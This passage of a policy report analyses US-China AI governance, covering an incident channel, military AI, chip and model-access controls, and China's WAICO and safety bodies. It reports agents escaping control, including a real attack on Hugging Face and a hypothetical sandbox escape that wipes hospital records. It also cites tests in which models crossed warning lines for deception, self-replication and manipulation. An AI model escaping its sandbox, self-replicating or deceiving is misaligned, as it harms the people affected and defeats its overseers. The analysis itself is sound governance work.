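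Two levels of notice would work better. Technical staff could exchange brief reports of any agent that had escaped control and entered a system in the other country. Reports of incidents that threatened lives or essential services would go straight to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, or infrastructure of similar importance, both leaders should hear of it quickly.

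The channel needs staff who can assess a technical report at any hour and know which officials to contact. Triolo thought they could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new bodies. The American institute is small, and its leadership is unsettled. In China, the Cyberspace Administration would be a plausible choice, but the Commerce Ministry has been handling the talks. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement identifies the staff or explains what happens after an alert.

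Protecting sensitive information is just as important, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on it. A useful warning describes what an agent did, which reveals some of what the model can do. If Chinese officials passed such details to Chinese laboratories, or American officials used a Chinese report to justify new sanctions, the next warning would be much vaguer or never arrive. The two governments could agree on a short standard form that leaves out how the developer built the model, and promise not to use its contents in trade or sanctions cases.

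Finally, each side has to know what the other will do after a warning. Otherwise the receiving government may take the message as a confession and retaliate. Officials who fear retaliation will delay the warning until they are certain what happened, which defeats its purpose.

### A test case: an agent disables a hospital

Chan's example was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco is testing an agent's hacking skill, and the agent gets out of its sandbox and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it wipes the patient records and shuts down the computers that schedule surgery. Doctors cancel operations and turn ambulances away. The incident looks to the hospital's technicians like an attack from the United States.

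They would probably know about it before the laboratory did. OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise an alarm about the attack on Hugging Face. A channel used only for warnings from the country responsible would therefore go unused in the first, most dangerous hours. Chinese officials should also be able to use it to ask whether an American laboratory is behind the intrusion, and their American counterparts should be able to make every large laboratory check its logs that day. The voluntary accord gives American officials no clear power to require this.

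Suppose the laboratory finds the runaway agent within three hours and tells Washington, where it is now six in the evening and seven in the morning in Chengdu. The case clearly meets Chan's threshold, so an American official with the authority to send a warning has to be on duty, and a Chinese official has to take the call. The Chinese side might not take it. China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

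The American official should be able to tell Beijing when the agent got in, which internet addresses it used, whether the laboratory has shut it down, and how to undo the damage. Details of the software flaw it exploited are harder to share. The hospital needs them to fix the flaw, but American hospitals may run the same software, and Chinese intelligence could exploit the flaw before those hospitals fixed it. If the two governments agreed on a rule in advance, such as telling the software's maker at the same time, they would avoid an argument during a crisis.

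Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a country that had attacked on purpose would also have a good reason to call it an accident. The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but saw no clear way for either government to assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

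Evidence that is hard to fake could make the message credible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before any call, Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance of an accident and a 70% chance of an attack. If an attacker would always claim an accident, the call leaves the chance of an accident at 30%. Now suppose the caller also has to hand over the agent's logs and let Chinese engineers question the laboratory's staff. Faking all that is difficult, so perhaps only one attacker in five would try. If every real accident leads to a call, the chance that this one is an accident rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%.

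The result also depends on how well laboratories monitor their own models. If they notice only half of their accidents in time, a call raises the probability that an incident was an accident to just 52%. Without a call, the probability is still 21%, so Chinese officials would be wrong to treat silence as proof of an attack. Better monitoring makes both a call and silence more informative.

The published terms contain no commitments about what happens next. Workable commitments might require the American laboratory to stop every run of that model that has internet access and to preserve its records. In return, China could delay retaliation for, say, 48 hours while its engineers checked the evidence. The channel might be less useful if the model were Chinese and the hospital American. If somebody in a third country had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model and lost control of it, the Chinese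 government would have no logs to share and might know less than the hospital.

### Human involvement in military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that neither president wanted AI to carry out major military actions on its own. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions, which differ in scope. The first covers any military decision that an AI system makes, including the choice of a single target, while the second covers only the start of a large operation.

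VOA reports that neither version appears in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi says that AI should remain under human control. Xinhua's English wording, printed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), does not mention armed forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech analysis, also found nothing about limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, or Xi may have said something general about human control that Bessent made more specific in retelling it. In either case, Beijing has not publicly committed to the rule Bessent described.

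Even if it had, a commander would not know what the rule required. "Major" could refer to the number of troops, the likely deaths or the risk of a wider war, and these don't always match. A single drone sinking a patrol boat near Taiwan would be a small action, but it could have enormous consequences. A cyberattack on a power grid might involve no troops. Missile defences sometimes have to fire faster than a person can decide, and a government could reasonably argue that shooting down an incoming missile is not a major action.

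The word "involved" is just as vague. Centrum.cz asks whether a person's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. If one officer approves a plan in the morning and a swarm of drones picks 200 targets in the afternoon, a person has been involved but has not chosen any of the targets. Confirming each strike would not fully solve this problem. An officer with an hour to check those 200 targets would have 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to do anything except trust the machine.

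Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios together would be a good task for the dialogue, because it would force officials to say what they mean by human involvement without requiring either side to reveal its weapons.

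The 2024 nuclear statement is much narrower and clearer. Both governments published it, and it concerns one decision that very few people can make. Bessent's version would cover far more of what armies do, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would operate or how anyone would monitor compliance. An outside observer cannot tell a drone that waits for a person's approval from one that does not. For now the understanding has some value as a sign that both presidents recognise the danger, but military planners could ignore it without consequence.

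### Where each government stands on slowing down and on international rules

Trump opposes slowing AI development. Before the September summit, he wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The day after the summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At APEC in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology almost completely good, though he said it had some bad elements and needed watching.

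He has also sounded more open to rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The statements are compatible if he means a few rules that each country writes for itself. In that case, he would accept an incident channel but refuse an international body or a limit on training.

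Xi talks much more about control. At the White House in September, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Yet China's published statements on the talks contain no proposal to slow development or cap the power of models. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing has also welcomed the dialogue as a way to advance the technology. Trump may therefore be right that Xi does not want to slow down either, though nothing Xi said confirms it. A country that is behind gains little from a pause that preserves the leader's advantage, unless it expects the leader to stop first.

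The two governments disagree more clearly about who should write the rules. China wants more countries involved and is promoting a world AI organisation, while Trump does not want an international regulator. Each position suits its country, because the United States can set many of the terms for frontier AI through its own companies, while China would have more influence in a large organisation where many poorer countries vote.

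In the same CNBC interview, Bessent also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the summit. To the Chinese government, the United States must seem to be offering to discuss shared dangers while treating Chinese progress as one of them.

### A ceiling or a starting point

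Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, suspects that the two governments can achieve little more than the modest results of September. Chan told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Events since September support both views. The Shenzhen meeting added an unwritten understanding without definitions, and the separate round of AI talks either did not happen or produced nothing that either government chose to announce.

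In *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) start from the same limited results. They wrote as the September summit ended, apparently without a formal AI agreement, and they argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis comes. The strongest reason is that an official who has never spoken to their counterpart has little basis for judging whether a strange story about a runaway AI agent is true, and will have to judge it within hours.

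The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. McGuire is talking about how much the governments can agree on, and he accepts that dialogue can help each understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes misunderstandings less likely without limiting anyone's capabilities. Regular talks would be worthwhile even if the governments never became able to agree on more. The arguments may differ on whether regular contact can make further agreement possible. Talks might do so by showing a sceptical government evidence of danger that it had not seen, which in the earlier two-country example would give it less reason to cheat. Nobody has yet shown that official talks have done this.

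Talks between the two countries' armed forces are somewhat encouraging. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They met even though the two countries still disagree about Taiwan and trade. But a memorandum on preventing military accidents, which Beijing announced after the September summit, has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it among themselves.

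By contrast, the AI talks have produced texts but few meetings. Officials did not hold another formal dialogue until 28 months after Geneva, and by then American AI agents were already breaking into other people's computers. Without waiting for a full set of rules, the governments could start an incident channel with two named offices, a short reporting form and a monthly test call. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. If the governments cannot manage it, McGuire is probably right about the ceiling. Trump and Xi could name the two offices at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time this year.

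## American controls on chips and model access

The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and later began to restrict rented computing power and AI models too. The Commerce Department released the newest restriction on China's access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, pushed it through.

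These controls could hinder safety talks by making China doubt American motives. They could also help by giving Washington something to offer and by keeping chips where someone can count them. So far the controls have not stopped the two presidents from meeting, but no published US-China agreement exchanges chips for a safety measure.

### How the thresholds work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, set the first performance limits in October 2022. It scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange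 data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This transfer speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips must constantly share their results.

Nvidia soon offered China the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to restrict a chip, and the density test covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine in larger numbers. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores just below the limit of 2,400 for chips of its density.

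| Nvidia chip | Score (TPP) | Link speed, gigabytes a second | October 2022 tests | October 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |

The H20 does arithmetic slowly but has fast memory, and memory speed matters more for running a finished model than for training one. A score based on arithmetic alone doesn't measure it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory itself. A shortage of that memory is now one of the main limits on Huawei's output.

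### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, then relented in July. The next month Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese officials asked whether the chips contained hidden tracking features and discouraged companies from buying them.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, which scores almost seven times as high. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and in January the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions are strict on paper. Nvidia can send China no more than half as many H200s as it ships to American customers for use in the United States,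 and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to China.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese-linked companies, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to the Associated Press (*Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so delivering all the approved chips would have raised its computing power by more than two-fifths. Three unnamed sources told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed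 his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, and that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

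The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it comes to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may not have booked most of the chips as sales by October, or the count may be wrong. But according to all the reports, China's government was by then a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than the American government.

### Rented chips and the November rule

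Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in third countries. Since October 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but BIS had not said whether that rule covered such rentals. Chip sales to Southeast Asia rose sharply. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

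The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company from China or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre already has the chips and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator must also apply for a licence. Owners and operators of data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to apply.

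BIS treats computing power above 12 million TPP as significant, whether it is in one data centre or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. Running continuously at 40% of their rated speed, a typical rate for training, these chips would need almost eight months to do the 6 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates it took to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites and use them to run its models for customers, but it could hardly train a frontier model that way.

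The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad for systems that recommend products or videos, and can still use data centres inside the United States (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

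BIS presents all this as closing a loophole. It goes further and maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which describes this position as hard to reconcile with the bureau's conduct. BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce another set of restrictions that would have limited such rentals.

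The rule applies to all countries, including Britain, so a British data centre would need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer. Otherwise Washington treats Britain as a trusted ally. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it was one of 18 allies that could have bought chips without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Britain's best-known decision about chips and China came in November 2022, when ministers ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh factory that did not make AI chips.

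### Copied models and excluded users

Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer might send the stronger model millions of questions and train its own model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies forbid competitors to distill their models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

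The count comes from the company making the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from them. If the accusation is right, chip controls protect less of the American lead than their supporters hope, because copying a model takes less computing power than developing the original. Copying also creates a safety problem, because whoever copies a model chooses which answers to train on and can copy its skills without its refusals. An American laboratory that wants to stop this will look for ways to keep Chinese users out, which may also exclude Chinese safety researchers.

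The American government has also treated access to a model as an export it can control. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Britain and other close allies could have expected approval. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond weights and used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

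A restriction based on nationality excludes people whom a safety agreement would need. It treats British testers the same as Chinese ones, and it also affects the many foreign scientists who work at laboratories around San Francisco. The November rule then removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The June decision showed that the government can still act against a particular model, but developers no longer have a fixed numerical threshold for when a model will need a licence. Other governments can't plan around such decisions either, which makes it harder for them to rely on American models for joint safety work.

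### What the controls do to trust

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "typical economic coercion", Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

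China had some grounds for complaint. According to The Business Times, the trade truce rested partly on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. American officials had their own complaints about slow deliveries of rare earth magnets. The rule's stated purpose, to prevent China from using advanced models to design weapons, spy and disrupt computer networks, also does little to reassure Beijing. That purpose gives BIS a reason to keep Chinese AI weak, whereas a safety agreement only needs Chinese laboratories to be careful. A Chinese official who has read the rule could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to limit dangerous models is also meant to keep Chinese AI weak.

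Even so, the Shenzhen meeting went ahead on the day the rule took effect. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Five days later China passed up an easy chance to retaliate. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a move widely seen as a reply to that month's American chip rules, and had suspended the ban in 2025. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, but China extended it by two months, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

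This is good evidence that chip controls don't prevent the presidents from talking. It is much weaker evidence about safety talks, because both men had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, such as tariffs and Xi's wish for calm before a party congress in 2027. There is no public record of the separate AI talks that officials had planned for 27 November. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that such talks had probably become less likely, and she blamed a scandal more than the rule. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for failing to act against the company. Guo said the Chinese saw an internal fight and "don't really know who they can talk to".

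### What Washington could get in return

The United States has already traded chip controls for a supply of minerals. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, and in November both governments suspended their measures. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, describes the American suspension as a result of the trade talks.

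Washington could also use access to chips to bargain over safety. Because BIS will judge applications from data centres case by case, it could license a Chinese laboratory's rented chips on condition that the laboratory tests its models for dangerous skills and reports serious incidents. Such an offer may fail, since China turned down most of the H200 chips it could have bought. But rented chips probably give Washington more to bargain with than H200 sales did. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that foreign rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Business Times.

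Congress could weaken any such offer, because a president can't credibly offer to relax controls that the next Congress may write into law. Democrats won both chambers in November, and CNA reports that a bill introduced in April would restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. On 20 November, however, Bessent said that the proper restrictions were in place and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further ones.

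Supporters also say the controls give the United States more time. If BIS enforces the new rule well, Chinese laboratories could lose much of the computing power they had expected to rent, and other customers would take the chips. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company's order backlog was so long that the rule would not reduce total sales, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Chinese models trail American ones by only four to eight months, even though Chinese laboratories have a small share of the world's chips, so a further cut may add months rather than years to the American lead. American companies also may not use that time to work on safety.

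### Chips that outsiders can count

Any future limit on AI training would depend on knowing roughly how many chips each side has. Export controls help with this when chips are sold under licence. Every H200 that goes to China legally passes through an American test laboratory, and a data centre that wants American chips now has to find out who owns its customers. Malaysia is independently going further. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

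When controls lead to a refusal, they can have the opposite effect, because a laboratory that loses its rented chips in Malaysia may buy smuggled ones or turn to Huawei, and foreign officials have little chance of counting either. Investors expected some of this. The day after the announcement, shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9%, while shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6%. Brian Wong, of the University of Hong Kong, told Bloomberg that China wants to end its dependence on American technology within two or three years.

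It is less clear how much the controls have caused China's drive to build its own chip industry. Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and held up the H200 when Washington was willing to allow sales of both, so it evidently wants a domestic industry even if that slows AI development. That industry is still far behind, as Huawei produces only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does. The controls have probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway.

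The effect on safety depends largely on how BIS handles the applications due by 17 February. If it refuses nearly all of them, it will slow Chinese laboratories but will no longer be able to monitor some of their work. If it approves many, with conditions on who uses the chips and for what, much of China's training could remain where outsiders can check it. Chinese companies could also move their work to data centres inside the United States, which the rule still allows. American officials could monitor them most easily there, but could also cut off their access overnight, so Beijing is unlikely to encourage the move.

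## China's safety bodies and its proposal for a world AI organisation

China has also raised its complaint about chip controls in its proposals for governing AI. Xi Jinping announced the first of them, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in Beijing on 18 October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules. His government wanted AI to stay under human control at all times and opposed using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply of AI technology.

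Later Chinese proposals repeat both demands. By late 2026 the proposals had led to a treaty organisation in Shanghai with 38 founding members, but neither the United States nor Britain had joined, and it had no known power to inspect or limit anyone's AI. Outside China, people disagree about whether Beijing mainly wants safer AI or more influence and better chips.

### From an initiative to an organisation

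The 2023 Initiative is a short list of principles. In it, China asked governments to test AI systems according to their risk, and developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict. It said that every country should have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and that none should form exclusive groups to hold others back. It also wanted countries to discuss an international AI institution within the UN, with a bigger say for developing countries. The Initiative sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

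Premier Li Qiang followed the Initiative with a 13-point action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Most of the points concern development, including data centres, energy, shared data, open-source software and training for poorer countries. The point on safety is more practical than anything in the Initiative, since it calls on countries to share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that day.

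Xi promoted the idea at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026 his government was stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and global AI governance.

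Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia were among the first signatories (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and one more had joined by early November. No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed. China is the only member with laboratories near the frontier, so even a binding WAICO rule would cover few frontier developers that Beijing could not already regulate alone.

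### What WAICO can do so far

Public descriptions of WAICO's work mention nothing that would bind a developer. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, gives the fullest list of its functions. WAICO will harmonise technical standards, make AI products work with one another and support open-source software, according to this list. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian site for accountants and lawyers, adds that it will help members coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and use AI in industry and medicine. Neither source mentions inspectors, tests of dangerous abilities or penalties.

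WAICO is also still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and would now work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical help for developing countries, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement in a decree published on 18 November, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of both the decree and the agreement's entry into force, so it may have confused the two.

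The members have held a first meeting in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls it a summit, although the Iranian speakers it names were officials rather than leaders. The Iranian speakers asked for a department on AI ethics and for every country to have affordable access to computing power and models, without discrimination. They also wanted governments to treat military AI as a serious danger. Iran has an obvious interest in access because it is under heavy American sanctions, but many poorer members without sanctions also lack access because they can't afford the chips.

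China's largest known offer to such countries is the 5,000 training places over five years that Xi promised developing countries. If the other 37 members shared them all equally, each would get about 27 a year. That could really help a small ministry where nobody understands AI, but it would not be enough to build a national AI industry.

China has also invited its rivals. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join the organisation, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az reports that Beijing has approached the European Commission too. China risks little with these invitations, since Trump has said repeatedly that he doesn't want international regulation of AI, and the Commission has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains.

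### The China AI Safety and Development Association

WAICO has no testing institute, and a separate body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, represents China scientifically abroad. The association debuted in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit there. Its Chinese name translates roughly as a "research network" for AI development and safety, which is a better description than its English name.

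The network's members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. Some of the scholars involved, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, also advise the government. The network lets them meet foreign institutes under a common name, but it does not replace the institutions they work for.

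| | AISI | CAISI | China AI Safety and Development Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Government institute | Centre within NIST | Network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies |
| Yearly budget | $80 million to $90 million | $10 million to $15 million | No known figure |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | None known |
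| Who tests models | Its own staff | Its own staff, with other agencies | Individual members |

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Its researchers set two limits for each danger, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception and self-replication.

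Those results are now old, and the laboratory builds its own models, so it is not a fully independent judge. But the list of dangers overlaps heavily with AISI's, so British and Chinese testers could compare methods without first having to agree on which dangers to test for.

The bigger difference is in their links to government. If AISI finds a serious flaw before a launch, it can tell the developer and British ministers at once. As far as outsiders know, the Chinese network has no comparable arrangement. A Chinese university can therefore be a good partner for research on loss of control without being able to say how the government would respond to a dangerous model. It also couldn't run the incident channel with Washington, because that requires officials who can speak for the state.

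### What the official framework says about loss of control

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It can cover concerns about an AI system escaping its operators, a stolen database, or a text that the Communist Party considers a threat to public order. Foreign readers can easily mistake a censorship rule for one about runaway AI, or dismiss a real safety measure as censorship.

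The AI Safety Governance Framework covers all of these. A national standards committee on cybersecurity published it in September 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and issued a second edition a year later. In the first edition, the committee said AI might one day obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. This is close to what Yoshua Bengio's team calls active loss of control. OpenAI's agents have since obtained outside resources on their own, in the attack on Hugging Face.

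The second edition of the framework made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and refers to risks to human survival. It calls for people to keep the final say over AI systems and be able to intervene when something goes wrong. It also proposes grading risks by how a system is used, how capable it is and how many people it affects. These criteria would give Chinese and American officials a starting point for the shared grading of incidents that their talks still lack.

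The framework is guidance, however, so a laboratory can ignore it without breaking the law. It doesn't set a capability level at which a developer must stop or require anyone to publish test results. But it does give advice on research and development, which China's binding rules on public AI services don't cover. A model like the ones that attacked Hugging Face would be at the research and development stage.

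### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

China officially prefers to write international AI rules at the United Nations. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern it, and the General Assembly set their terms in resolution 79/325 (2025). China endorsed the panel and the dialogue in its 2025 action plan.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly summary for governments, without recommending policies. Governments, companies and researchers then discuss the summary at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution scheduled meetings of the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI or can bind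 governments.

The panel does much the same job as the International AI Safety Report, but governments that suspect the West of writing the rules would find the panel harder to dismiss. The report grew out of a British summit and AISI staff run it, while the General Assembly appointed the panel's members from every region. The disadvantage is that a panel chosen partly for geographical balance has to cover subjects ranging from jobs to languages, and may have less to say about the newest frontier models.

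The American government has turned against both bodies. It let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. A month later, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a serious overreach by the UN. The panel still includes two American scientists, along with two Chinese scientists.

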